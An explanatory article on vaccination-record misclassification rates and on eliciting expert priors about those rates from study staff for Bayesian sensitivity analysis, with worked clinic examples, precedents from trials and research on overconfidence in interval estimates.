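# Expert-elicited misclassification rates as priors in Bayesian sensitivity analysis

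## What is a misclassification rate, and why must it sometimes be guessed?

Medical and public health studies often depend on a yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether a patient had a vaccine, a worker handled a certain chemical, or somebody caught an infection. Some of these facts are recorded wrongly. Statisticians call such errors misclassification, and a misclassification rate measures how common they are. In many studies nobody has measured this rate. One remedy is to ask the people who run the study how high the rate plausibly is, turn their answers into probability distributions, and see how much the study's result changes. This method comes from Bayesian statistics, which uses probability distributions to express beliefs about unknown quantities. It is a form of bias analysis, which recomputes a study's result under stated assumptions about its errors.

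Suppose a clinic's records show 300 of its 1,000 patients as vaccinated and 700 as unvaccinated. All 300 recorded vaccinations took place, but 7% of the 700, or 49 people, were vaccinated elsewhere, perhaps at a pharmacy or at work, and nobody told the clinic. The true count is then 349, or 34.9% of patients, while the records show 30%.

The clinic's error rate depends on which group you divide by. The 49 people are 7% of the patients recorded as unvaccinated, 14% of the 349 vaccinated patients, and 4.9% of all patients. A clinic manager asked how often the records are wrong could truthfully give any of these numbers.

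Epidemiologists therefore use separate terms. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive patients who are recorded as positive, here 300 of 349, or 86%. Specificity is the share of truly negative patients who are recorded as negative, here all 651 unvaccinated patients, or 100%. The hidden-positive rate is the share of patients recorded as negative who are truly positive, here 49 of 700, or 7%. Its technical name is the false omission rate, and many authors report only its complement, the negative predictive value, which is 93% here.

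Confusing these terms can make the correction much too small or too large. If the manager says "about 7%", meaning 7% of the 700, and the analyst takes it to mean 7% of vaccinated patients, the analyst will add 23 people to the count instead of 49. If the manager says "about 14%", meaning the share of vaccinated patients whom the records miss, and the analyst applies it to the 700, the analyst will add 98 people, twice as many as they should.

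### The same records, five error rates

Real records show wider gaps. *Validation of influenza vaccination status using health administrative databases* (Amoud, Kwong and colleagues, 2025) compared the billing records of doctors and pharmacists in Ontario with what 31,390 survey respondents said about their flu shots in the past year. It treated the survey answers as the truth. The following rates all come from its four basic counts.

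| Error | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people missing from the records (1 − sensitivity) | 5,324 of 13,358 | 39.9% |
| Recorded as unvaccinated, in truth vaccinated (hidden-positive rate) | 5,324 of 23,082 | 23.1% |
| Unvaccinated people recorded as vaccinated (1 − specificity) | 274 of 18,032 | 1.5% |
| Recorded as vaccinated, in truth unvaccinated | 274 of 8,308 | 3.3% |
| Any wrong entry | 5,598 of 31,390 | 17.8% |

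The rates can even move in opposite directions. Among Ontarians aged 65 and over, the records missed 27% of vaccinated people, compared with 52% among younger people. Yet 42% of the older people recorded as unvaccinated had in fact had the shot, compared with 19% of the younger ones, because 71% of the older group were vaccinated and only 31% of the younger group. Where most people are vaccinated, even good records leave many vaccinated people among those with no entry. A hidden-positive rate from one site is therefore a poor guide to another site with a different level of vaccination, even if staff at both keep records equally well.

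### One equation with three unknowns

The share of positives that a study observes has two parts: true positives whom the records catch, and true negatives whom the records wrongly list as positive. This gives the formula

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

*Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation* (Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2012) gives a worked example for diagnostic tests, where the same arithmetic applies. If 20% of a population has an infection, a test with 80% sensitivity detects 16% of the population and misses 4%. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy 80%, or another 8% of the population. The observed share is therefore 24%, because the missed infections partly offset the false positives.

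Whether false positives or false negatives distort an estimate more depends on the true share. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulated nine true shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. Specificity drove nearly all of the gap between observed and true share at the low end, where almost everyone is truly negative and even a small error rate among them produces many false positives, while sensitivity drove it at the high end. Crane, Hurley and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a low true share in *Accuracy of Surveys for Estimating Coverage for Hepatitis A and B Vaccinations*. Adults at risk of hepatitis A in Colorado reported their own vaccinations with a sensitivity of only 52.5%, which on its own would lead to a large underestimate. But the survey overestimated coverage, at 20.2% against 14.6% in the records, because about 15% of the many unvaccinated people said they had been vaccinated.

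Anyone who knows sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 24%, 80% and 90%, this equation gives the 20% that the example began with. But a study provides only the observed share, and Speybroeck and colleagues point out that one equation cannot determine three unknowns. In the clinic, each row below produces exactly the 300 recorded vaccinations.

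| True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct entries | False entries | Recorded as vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 85% | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 34.9% | 86% | 100% | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 275 | 25 | 300 |

The clinic's own totals give no reason to prefer one row over another. A clinic ten times as large with the same observed share would have the same four rows, so more data of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity.

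The observed share does rule out some values of sensitivity and specificity, provided that the two add up to more than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, vaccinated and unvaccinated people would be equally likely to have a vaccination on record, and the record would carry no information. Tran and Perkins (2025), in *Misclassification of yellow fever vaccination status revealed through hierarchical Bayesian modeling*, build the condition into their model for this sort of reason. The observed share is a weighted average of sensitivity and 1 − specificity, and the condition makes 1 − specificity the smaller of the two, so the observed share must lie between them. For the clinic, this means a sensitivity of at least 30% and a specificity of at least 70%, which is a very loose constraint.

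An observed share outside these limits conflicts with the assumed error rates. Suppose the test with 90% specificity had come back positive for only 5% of people. False positives alone should have produced about 10%, and the solved formula gives a true share of −7%. (Speybroeck and colleagues print −48%, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect their point.) Either chance had a large effect or, more likely in a big sample, the test's specificity is better than 90%.

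### Errors that differ between groups

Most studies compare groups, usually with the odds ratio. The odds of vaccination are the number vaccinated divided by the number not vaccinated, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. Suppose two clinics of 1,000 patients each record 300 vaccinations, and staff at one have been trained in talking about vaccines. The recorded odds ratio is 1. If the hidden-positive rate is 7% at the clinic with trained staff and 2% at the other, the true counts are 349 and 314, and the true odds ratio is 1.17.

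This is differential misclassification, in which error rates differ between the groups being compared. Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, tested such training among 338,718 US veterans at ten health care facilities and reported an adjusted odds ratio of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.50). A difference of a few percentage points in record quality between the arms could create an effect as large as this estimate, or hide one.

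When a yes-or-no measure has the same error rates in both groups, the errors tend to pull the odds ratio towards 1. With true shares of 50% and 40%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, an odds ratio of 1.5 shrinks to 1.33. Researchers often use this to argue that their result is, if anything, too cautious. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, a methods guide, warns that the assumption of equal error rates is often incorrect. Groups can also have the same error rate by one measure and different rates by another. Suppose one clinic has recorded 300 vaccinations per 1,000 patients and another 600, and at both clinics 7% of the patients with no recorded vaccination were in fact vaccinated. The sensitivities of their records are then 86% and 96%.

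Comparing two groups also leaves too few equations. The groups give two observed shares, but there are four unknowns: two true shares, a sensitivity and a specificity. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) notes that the observed counts cannot identify a model with all four unknown. Differential errors raise the number of unknowns to six.

### Why error rates differ from site to site

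A site is a clinic, hospital or study centre with its own records, and the completeness of those records depends on where its patients get their shots. *Accuracy of data on influenza vaccination status* (2009) reports a telephone survey of people aged 50 to 79 with no flu shot on record at four US care organisations. The records' sensitivity was 51%, 68%, 79% and 89% at the four organisations, and the hidden-positive rate ranged from 13% to 54%. Of the missing shots, 58% were given elsewhere, mostly at workplaces, and the rest were given by the organisations themselves but never recorded.

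Pharmacies matter more now. Ontario allowed pharmacists to give flu shots in 2012, and by 2013–2014 about 24% of the recorded vaccinations that Amoud and colleagues found appeared only in pharmacy claims. A site with only doctors' billing data would miss all of these. Billing rules can also exclude a whole class of shots. In Germany, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of different vaccines*, company physicians never send the reimbursement code to the patient's insurer, because the employer pays.

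In the United States, insurance data can miss many vaccinations unless they are linked to a state immunization registry, a database to which vaccinators report the doses they give. Schneider, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Immunization Information Systems in Ascertainment of COVID-19 Vaccinations*, studied 5.1 million insured people in 11 states. Insurance claims alone showed that 32.8% had received at least one COVID-19 dose; adding registry data raised this to 48.1%. Claims alone identified 46% of the vaccinated people found in the combined data in one state and 81% in another. In the second state, the combined data still seemed to miss 44% of vaccinated people when compared with the estimate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The 44% is rough because the CDC figures cover the general population, not only the insured. Even so,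 close agreement between two incomplete sources is weak evidence that either is complete.

Depending on the law, a vaccination registry may include everyone, let people opt out or require them to opt in, according to CDC's *IIS Policy and Legislation*. Staff habits also matter. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 bivalent vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 infection* found that at nursing homes where staff checked charts, vaccination cards and registries by hand, only 94 of 4,864 residents (under 2%) had a booster recorded in the registry but not in the home's record.

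In the veterans' trial, the link to state registries could favour one arm. Seal and colleagues explain that the system queries most state registries when a patient comes in for care, so veterans who visit more often have more complete records. An intervention that only brought people into the clinic would therefore seem to raise vaccination, which is partly why they left the registry records out of their main analysis.

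### Why nobody has checked

The direct way to learn an error rate is to check a subset of records, called a validation sample, against a better source. For adult vaccinations, a better source is hard to find. Crane and colleagues state that the United States has no single comprehensive one, and their own standard, health records plus the Colorado registry, omits shots from other states and from providers who did not report. They checked people's memories against records, while Amoud and colleagues checked records against memories. Both choices are defensible, since a flu shot within the past year is easier to remember than a hepatitis series from decades ago, but neither study had an error-free standard.

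People also have to cooperate. *Influenza vaccination accuracy among adults* (2024) obtained answers from 777 of the 1,740 adults in one season's survey. In Colorado, about four in ten responded, and over a third of those did not know whether they had been vaccinated. McGreevy, Murray and Montero (2023), in *Assessing the Immunization Information System and Electronic Health Record interface accuracy*, looked up 4,114 patients of unknown status in the Kansas and Missouri registries and found that 44% had been vaccinated. When they tried to check the registries themselves, some charts were incomplete and some patients did not reply.

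Even a sound validation study covers only one place and time. *Durability of the Single-Dose Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine in the Prevention of COVID-19 Infections* linked insurance claims to the Louisiana registry and found that the claims missed about 40% of vaccinations. It assumed that 40% were missed across its whole US study and also tried values from 0% to 70%. National totals pointed to a similar figure, so the assumption was reasonable on average, but whether it held in every state was a matter of judgement.

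The veterans' trial also required site-level judgement. Kaplan, Calvert and colleagues (2024) report in *Misclassification of Vaccination Status in Electronic Health Records* that, according to state registries, between 3.1% and 7.4% of the patients recorded as unvaccinated in each health care system had been vaccinated. A further 9% to 31% had no registry vaccination record, and no data could show how many of them had been vaccinated. The trial team had to choose a plausible fraction for this group before it could correct the counts.

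### How a judgement enters the calculation

A Bayesian analysis expresses such a judgement as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what somebody believes about a quantity before using the study's data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution for that quantity. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the quantity with 95% probability, given the model, the prior and the data.

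Speybroeck and colleagues illustrate the effect of uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity with a hypothetical group of 500 people, of whom 120 test positive. With sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 90%, the posterior for the true share has a mean of 20.2% and a 95% credible interval from 14.9% to 25.8%. When they let sensitivity range from 70% to 90% and specificity from 85% to 95%, the mean is almost the same, at 20.1%, but the interval widens to between 11.3% and 29.3%. The first interval was narrower only because it treated the guessed sensitivity and specificity as known. They prefer to call the result an "informed" share rather than a "true" one because it depends so much on the prior.

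Bayesian sensitivity analysis repeats such a calculation under different plausible priors and reports how much the posterior changes. Sensitivity here means responsiveness to assumptions, not the sensitivity of a record. If an odds ratio stays above 1 under every prior that informed people would defend, the unmeasured errors are less of a concern. If it crosses 1 when one site's error rate rises by only a few percentage points, the finding depends on the value assumed for that rate.

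The weak point is the source of the priors. Columbia Public Health reports no consensus on how best to construct them and warns that relying heavily on expert opinion can bring the experts' biases into the analysis. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), which proposes a method for studies without validation data, criticizes Bayesian alternatives for depending on "strict and difficult" procedures for eliciting priors, that is, for expressing a person's uncertainty as numbers.

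## How is a study team asked for the error rates at its sites?

Much of the work of elicitation happens before anyone gives a number. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, divides the procedure into eight stages. The first four, which come before the session, are choosing the quantities, choosing the participants, planning the format and preparing the participants. After the session, the analyst combines the answers, shows participants the result and refines it with them.

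### Choosing who answers

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the expert, who knows the subject, from the analyst, who turns the expert's answers into a prior, and the facilitator, who runs the session. One person often acts as both analyst and facilitator, and software can do part of the facilitator's job.

At a clinic, the relevant knowledge is usually spread across several people. The record manager knows which outside sources feed the records, the study coordinator knows which patients stopped coming, and the nurse hears from patients about shots they got at work. Asking at least two of them is worthwhile.

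Trials that have asked their own staff about missing outcomes offer some precedents. For IMPROVE, which compared two ways of repairing a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, Mason, Gomes and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*, approached only lead investigators and trial coordinators who had been in post for at least two years. POPPI, a trial of psychological support in intensive care, also included people from outside its sites. Mason, Grieve and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses*, report that these outsiders were 39 of the 55 people who answered a question about their workplace. Outsiders can judge how patients generally behave, but they cannot know about problems at a particular site, such as a two-month failure of a clinic's link to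 the state registry.

Insiders may be grading their own work. *Expert opinion in statistical models* (Kuhnert, Hayes and colleagues, 2009) describes an Australian air force programme in which staff scored young guard dogs on four tasks. One assessor consistently gave the best possible mark to a dog they had fostered. A record manager asked how many vaccinations the records miss is in a similar position, which is another reason to also ask someone else at the site.

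### Turning an error rate into a countable question

A question about a site's error rate should specify the group to divide by, the event and the date, because the same records can have five different error rates. "What is your misclassification rate?" specifies none of these. A better question is: "Think of all the patients whom your clinic lists as unvaccinated on 31 March. On average, how many in every 100 had already had the vaccine somewhere else?" Staff could in principle count these patients. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reviews the argument for asking about observable quantities when people find it hard to think about a model's parameters.

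The words "on average" matter because, if the question is about one particular group of 100 patients, a careful respondent will include chance variation in the range, and the prior will be too wide. Even somebody who knew that the rate was exactly 7% should expect anywhere from about 2 to 12 such patients in a group of 100. Mason and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their IMPROVE questionnaire and recommend new wording for future use. The questionnaire asked for a range of plausible values, which could mean the range across patients or the respondent's doubt about the average patient.

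Each error rate needs its own question. Kaplan and colleagues allow for three at every site:

- the share of eligible patients with no recorded dose who in fact got one during the study
- the share of patients listed as unvaccinated who had already had the vaccine before the study, and so should not have been in it
- the same share among patients listed as vaccinated

Their analysis of the veterans' trial needed only the first, because it counted any dose, whatever the patient had received before.

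Trying the questions out on a few people reveals misunderstandings with little effort. Leal, Wordsworth and colleagues (*Eliciting expert opinion for economic models*, 2007) tested several question formats on people in their department before developing their computer-based tool. In POPPI's pilot, people found it hard to judge a patient's quality of life as a single score, so the team let them set pain, mobility and three other aspects separately and watch the score change.

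### Evidence, practice and private answers

Respondents should all start from the same facts. A briefing sheet for a clinic might state whether its records draw on a registry and on pharmacy claims, how many patients it lists as unvaccinated, and what any partial check of the records has found. In *Bayesian Estimation for Diagnostic Testing of Biosecurity Risk Material*, Clarke and Jones wanted to know how often flowers, travellers and containers arriving in Australia carried spores of myrtle rust, a fungal plant disease. They gave their 13 participants background on the fungus and on where the sampled objects came from. Seven participants had worked on the fungus, and the other six were included from related fields to make the group's judgements more diverse.

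Evidence can also reduce how much a team has to judge. In the veterans' trial, the vaccinations found in state registries gave Kaplan and colleagues a minimum error rate for most health care systems, and counting all the patients with no registry record as vaccinated gave a maximum. They then had to judge only what fraction of these undocumented patients had been vaccinated. In one system, registries confirmed vaccination for 7.4% of the patients listed as unvaccinated, and another 10.9% had no registry record. If the most likely fraction is a quarter, the most likely hidden-positive rate is 7.4% + 0.25 × 10.9%, or 10.1%.

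The briefing should leave out the study's own results, because someone who knows that the trial found a small benefit may unintentionally choose error rates that enlarge it or explain it away. IMPROVE's results were already published when Mason and colleagues asked their questions, and 15 of the 26 respondents had read the paper. Their answers differed little from the others', but Mason and colleagues still recommend asking before the results are known. In the veterans' trial, the team decided that the highest of its three assumed fractions, 66%, was unrealistic because most of the undocumented patients seldom used the veterans' health system. The reason is sensible, but Kaplan and colleagues present this judgement after the odds ratios, so a reader cannot tell whether the odds ratios influenced it.

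Respondents then practice on questions whose answers the facilitator knows. A good example comes from the Ontario comparison of billing records with survey answers: of every 100 people with no flu shot in the billing records, how many said they had had one? Respondents write down a range, then learn that the answer is 23. This shows them what the question means and how easily a range can miss the right answer. In POPPI, Mason and colleagues judged the quality of each person's answers from written comments, but they regard questions with known answers as a promising alternative and a priority for research.

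Each person then answers alone, before hearing colleagues' estimates. Kuhnert and colleagues describe how seven experts estimated the share of Indian mango orchards infested with seed weevils. Each gave an initial range and a best guess. The group then compared and discussed the answers, mainly to expose different readings of the question, and each person gave a final answer that the group did not discuss. In a similar discussion, site staff may discover that one of them counts shots given at the hospital next door as "elsewhere" and another does not.

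Showing people what their answers imply can correct larger mistakes. In another case that Kuhnert and colleagues describe, a fish biologist estimated the typical lengths of longtail tuna in the sea and in gillnets. The analysts calculated that these estimates implied an unrealistic density of about 138 fish per square kilometre. When the answers were graphed and discussed, it emerged that the biologist had relied on Taiwanese catch records, and a second attempt gave 1.8. The equivalent check for a clinic is to convert the rate into a number of patients and ask, "Your answer means that 49 of your 700 patients recorded as unvaccinated had the shot elsewhere. Does that sound right?"

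Finally, the facilitator records the reasons for each answer and for each change. In POPPI, two reviewers independently read the written reasons and excluded people who had clearly misunderstood the task, some of whom had left several on-screen controls untouched. The team had agreed on the principles for exclusion beforehand but set the detailed criteria only after seeing the answers, which it acknowledges went against its own advice.

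### Four ways of asking for a range

The simplest format asks for the lowest, the highest and the most likely value. Nearly everybody understands it, and analysts often join the three points into a triangular distribution. But "lowest" has no stated probability, so one coordinator may give the lowest rate she can imagine and another the lowest she would expect in an ordinary year. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The rate has a 5% chance of falling below the first and a 5% chance of exceeding the second. In their example, a research team thinks that 5% is the most likely rate, sets the percentiles at 3% and 15%, and rules out anything below 2% or above 20%.

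In a second format, used in both the weevil and the myrtle rust exercises, people give the lowest value, the highest value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two ends. Because people choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales the ranges to a common one, usually 80%. Suppose a nurse gives a range of 2% to 12% with a best guess of 5%, and is 60% confident in the range. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, so the lower end becomes 5 − 3 × 1.33, or 1%, and the upper end becomes 5 + 7 × 1.33, or about 14%. This rescaling is a rule of thumb, and it can push the lower end below zero, in which case the analyst has to cut the range off at zero.

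Dstl's guide explains the median and quartiles step by step. The respondent first sets a feasible range and then a median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. The quartiles split each half into two parts that the respondent considers equally likely. A coordinator with a median of 7% might choose quartiles of 5% and 10%, judging the rate equally likely to be below 5%, between 5% and 7%, between 7% and 10%, or above 10%. As a check, the facilitator can ask whether the coordinator would be equally willing to bet £10 on the rate being inside or outside the range from 5% to 10%.

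Dstl's guide suggests asking people for the most likely value and treating it as the median, to avoid confusing them, but this can bias the prior for an error rate downwards. Although the two values are the same for a symmetric distribution, a rate that is most likely 5%, cannot fall below 2% and might reach 15% is probably above 5%, so 5% is too low for the median.

The fourth format, which Dstl lists as the trial roulette method, asks people to distribute chips or points over a row of bins. White (2004), in *Eliciting and using expert opinions about informatively missing outcome data*, used a version of it for QUATRO, a trial of counselling to help people with schizophrenia keep taking their medication. Staff spread 100 points over nine bands, from "non-responders worse by 13 or more" to "non-responders better by 13 or more". This gives a rough picture of the whole distribution, including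 any skew. However, someone has to choose the bands, and Falconer and colleagues warn that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given.

| Format | Numbers per rate | What the analyst gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, highest, most likely | 3 | A peak and a range of unknown probability | "Lowest" means different things to different people |
| Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence | 4 | A range with a stated probability | Rescaling is a rule of thumb |
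| Range, median and quartiles | 5 | Four equally likely intervals | Usually needs training or a facilitator |
| Chips in bins | One per bin | A rough shape | The choice of bins influences the answer |

In a newer variation, the respondent moves and stretches a curve with on-screen sliders. IMPROVE's tool allowed only symmetric curves. POPPI's had separate controls for the uncertainty on each side of the peak, which better suits an error rate close to zero.

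If staff answer by email, with nobody to explain the task, the best compromise is probably to ask for their lowest, highest and best-guess error rates and how confident they are. If a facilitator can sit with them, asking for the median and quartiles gives more information about the middle of the distribution, which people judge better than the extremes.

### Published protocols

Several published protocols combine these steps, and they differ mainly in how the group reaches its final answer. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a package of documents, templates and software developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley at the University of Sheffield. Experts usually meet in a group, give their judgments privately, discuss them, and then agree on one distribution that an impartial listener might hold after hearing the discussion. The developers believe that an untrained facilitator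 who follows the documents carefully can run a competent session.

In the Delphi method, people need not meet. A coordinator collects anonymous answers, sends round a summary, often with reasons, and asks again, usually for two or more rounds. This suits staff in different time zones, and a junior nurse does not have to openly contradict a senior doctor, but misunderstandings are harder to clear up. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each person answers privately, takes part in a group discussion, and then answers privately again. The analyst averages the second answers. The weevil exercise followed much the same sequence.

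The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance is a 278-page manual for organisations that regularly need expert judgements. According to SHELF's *reading list*, it covers SHELF, Delphi and Roger Cooke's "classical method", which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The guidance also assigns the framing of the problem, the choice of experts and method, and the running of the session to separate groups of people. Few clinical studies could staff all of these groups, but they can at least have someone other than the analyst check the wording of the questions.

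Mason and colleagues developed the IMPROVE questionnaire partly because they considered group methods too slow and expensive for many trials. Group methods have the same drawbacks in a study with 30 sites. A reasonable compromise is to collect private answers by email, hold one video call for each group of similar sites, and then collect revised answers.

### What happened when trial teams were asked about missing outcomes

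The closest documented precedents for asking study teams about error rates come from trials in which some patients never returned their final questionnaires. Staff estimated how those patients had fared compared with the ones who replied. *Eliciting and using expert opinions about dropout bias in randomized controlled trials* (White, Carpenter and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem, and an earlier talk by White describes two such exercises.

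| Trial | People who answered | How | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUATRO | Staff at all 4 centres | Emailed sheet, before data collection | Non-responders worse by 3.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 |
| Peer review trial at the *British Medical Journal* | 22 staff of the journal | Similar sheet, after data collection but without sight of the data | Non-responders worse by 0.21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46 |
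| IMPROVE | 26 of 46 asked | Web tool, by email or at a conference | Best guesses for non-responders after open surgery averaged 61 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 17 between people |
| POPPI | 68 of 113 asked, 59 usable | Web tool, by email with reminders | A 43% chance that the programme reduced symptoms under the most sceptical person's prior, 94% under the most enthusiastic person's |

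In IMPROVE, people's best guesses differed from one another by about as much as each person was unsure of their own. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average, was 17 points between people, and the uncertainty that individuals stated for their own guesses averaged 16. On average, nurses expected non-responders to have recovered 6 points better than responders after open surgery, while doctors expected them to be 9 points worse off. With only 8 nurses and 17 doctors, this difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that a study which asks only doctors may get a different prior from one that asks only nurses.

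Four people who piloted the IMPROVE questionnaire face to face took 20 minutes on average. Each participant in the main exercise was offered a £20 gift card. More than half of the 26 answers were collected at a conference, after weeks of email reminders. The priors changed the trial's estimated gain in quality of life from the less invasive repair only from 0.062 to 0.076, but they made its 95% credible interval almost twice as wide.

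White asked the QUATRO centres how strongly their beliefs about the two trial arms were linked, on a scale from 0 (knowing the truth about one arm would tell you nothing about the other) to 1 (it would tell you everything). The four centres answered 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1. White wondered whether they truly disagreed or the question was too difficult. Beliefs about error rates at different sites raise the same question of how strongly they are linked, and asking directly for a correlation is unlikely to work any better there.

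Staff at one QUATRO centre asked why the trial team was guessing about the missing data instead of collecting them, and devised a short questionnaire for patients' carers. This is a good reason to hold the exercise early, because clinic staff who are embarrassed by how little they know about their unvaccinated patients may decide to telephone 50 of them.

### When there are dozens of sites

The precedents asked about one trial as a whole, and asking about each site would take much longer. The veterans' trial had about 90 clinics in ten health care systems, so three rates for each clinic would mean about 270 distributions. People who tested the IMPROVE questionnaire drew three curves in 20 minutes, so a single panel would need about 30 hours at that pace. Each clinic could instead answer about its own records in 20 minutes, but nobody else in the discussion would know that clinic well. If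 only 60% of the clinics replied, as in POPPI, 36 would have no estimate.

Grouping sites shortens the elicitation most. Kaplan and colleagues estimated rates for the ten systems rather than the clinics, because the clinics were too small to give reliable registry figures. Eliciting three rates for each of ten systems would take a little over three hours, and eliciting one rate for each would take just over an hour. The groups should reflect what causes the errors, such as whether a site has a registry link or which consent rules its state has. Geography or size alone may not matter. One system in the veterans' trial had no registry data and another made little use of its registry, so the team gave both the average rates of the other systems. This was convenient, but it treated their registry use as typical when it was not.

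Another option is to ask about a typical site and the spread around it. The facilitator might ask, "At a typical site, how many in every 100 patients listed as unvaccinated had the vaccine elsewhere?" and then, "If you lined up 20 sites from the lowest rate to the highest, what would the rates at the second and nineteenth be?" Both questions are needed because somebody can be very unsure about the typical rate and still be confident that all the sites are alike. Oakley's *SHELF* software can help with the second question. It includes functions for eliciting how much results vary between studies in a meta-analysis, which has the same structure as variation between sites. With this approach, staff need to give separate answers only for sites they know to be unusual.

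Judging a shared fraction requires even fewer questions. The team in the veterans' trial applied one fraction of undocumented patients to every system in a trial arm and used registry data to account for differences between systems. This assumes that undocumented patients are equally likely to have been vaccinated everywhere. The team also set the 5th and 95th percentiles by rule, one percentage point either side of the most likely rate, which implies near certainty within each scenario. Yet in one system, raising the fraction from 25% to 50% moved the most likely rate from 11.6% to 19.3%. The real uncertainty was in the fraction, so the team should have asked staff to give a range for it.

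Falconer and colleagues also recommend splitting up the task and using plain language to prevent fatigue. POPPI split the task by randomly assigning each person to one of its two questionnaires.

### A question sheet for one site

The sheet below is for the clinic from the previous section, which lists 700 of its 1,000 patients as unvaccinated. Two or three people there fill it in separately. The registry figures are invented.

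1. Your role, and how long you have worked at this clinic.
2. What we know. Your clinic lists 700 patients as unvaccinated on 31 March. The state registry shows that 28 of them had the vaccine elsewhere. Another 84 have no registry file. The other 588 have a file that shows no dose, and we will treat them as unvaccinated unless you tell us why we should not.
3. Practice. In Ontario, researchers compared billing records with a survey. Of every 100 people with no flu shot in the records, how many said they had had one? Write down your lowest and highest plausible values and your best guess, then turn the page for the answer.
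4. Now think of patients like the 84 with no registry file. On average, how many in every 100 had the vaccine by 31 March?
   - Lowest plausible number
   - Highest plausible number
   - Best guess
   - How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?
5. Where would these patients have had the vaccine? What would have to be true for your highest number to be right, and for your lowest?
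6. Did anything change during the study in how your clinic asks about or records vaccines given elsewhere? If so, what and when?
7. After the discussion: your revised four numbers, and your reason for any change.

Question 6 is meant to detect differential misclassification without mentioning the clinic's trial arm or the trial's results. If the training made staff ask more patients about outside shots, the answer should show that.

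Suppose a nurse answers question 4 with a lowest value of 10%, a highest value of 45% and a best guess of 25%. Of the 700 patients, 28 (4%) are confirmed and 84 (12%) are undocumented. Her best guess gives a hidden-positive rate of 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 7%, or 49 patients. Her lowest and highest values give 5.2% and 9.4%, before any rescaling for how sure she is.

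## What do people get wrong when they state error rates?

Most psychology experiments on how people state uncertain numbers use questions about things like populations, prices and forecasts. In the experiments closest to a clinic's records, epidemiologists estimated disease rates, auditors estimated account balances and spreadsheet developers judged the accuracy of their own work. None of them checked clinic staff's estimates of how many vaccinations their records miss. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that such tests are rare because it is difficult and expensive to have high-level experts carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar tools. The experiments therefore show which way a site coordinator is likely to err, but only roughly how far.

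### Ranges that are too narrow

A person is calibrated if the ranges they call 90% certain contain the true value about 90% of the time, and few people are. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% ranges on 40 quantities. Half concerned the university and half the IT industry, so each group knew one subject much better than the other. The researchers told everyone to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the true value.

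Questions about percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, most resemble a question about error rates. On these, people's ranges contained the truth 44% of the time in their own field and 41% of the time outside it. People who knew more gave ranges centered closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. A record manager's best guess therefore deserves more trust than an outsider's, but her range does not. Analysts may easily expect too much of experts' ranges, as another 136 students did when they predicted that the ranges would contain the truth 75% of the time.

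Other professionals have done both better and worse. The figures below for epidemiologists and ecologists come from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). The others come from McKenzie and colleagues' experiment or from earlier studies they review.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Stated confidence | Ranges containing the truth |
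|---|---|---|---|
| Students and IT professionals, each on their own field | Percentages | 90% | 44% |
| Experts and informed novices in finance | Exchange rates a day and a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals | Quantities in their own fields | 90% or 95% | 40–60% |
| Epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists | Disease rates and marine animal populations | 80% | 68% |
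| Auditors | Account balances | 98% | 93% |

The encouraging result comes from the auditors, because an account balance is a record that may contain errors. However, the experimenters trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so the training may explain the result as much as their auditing experience does.

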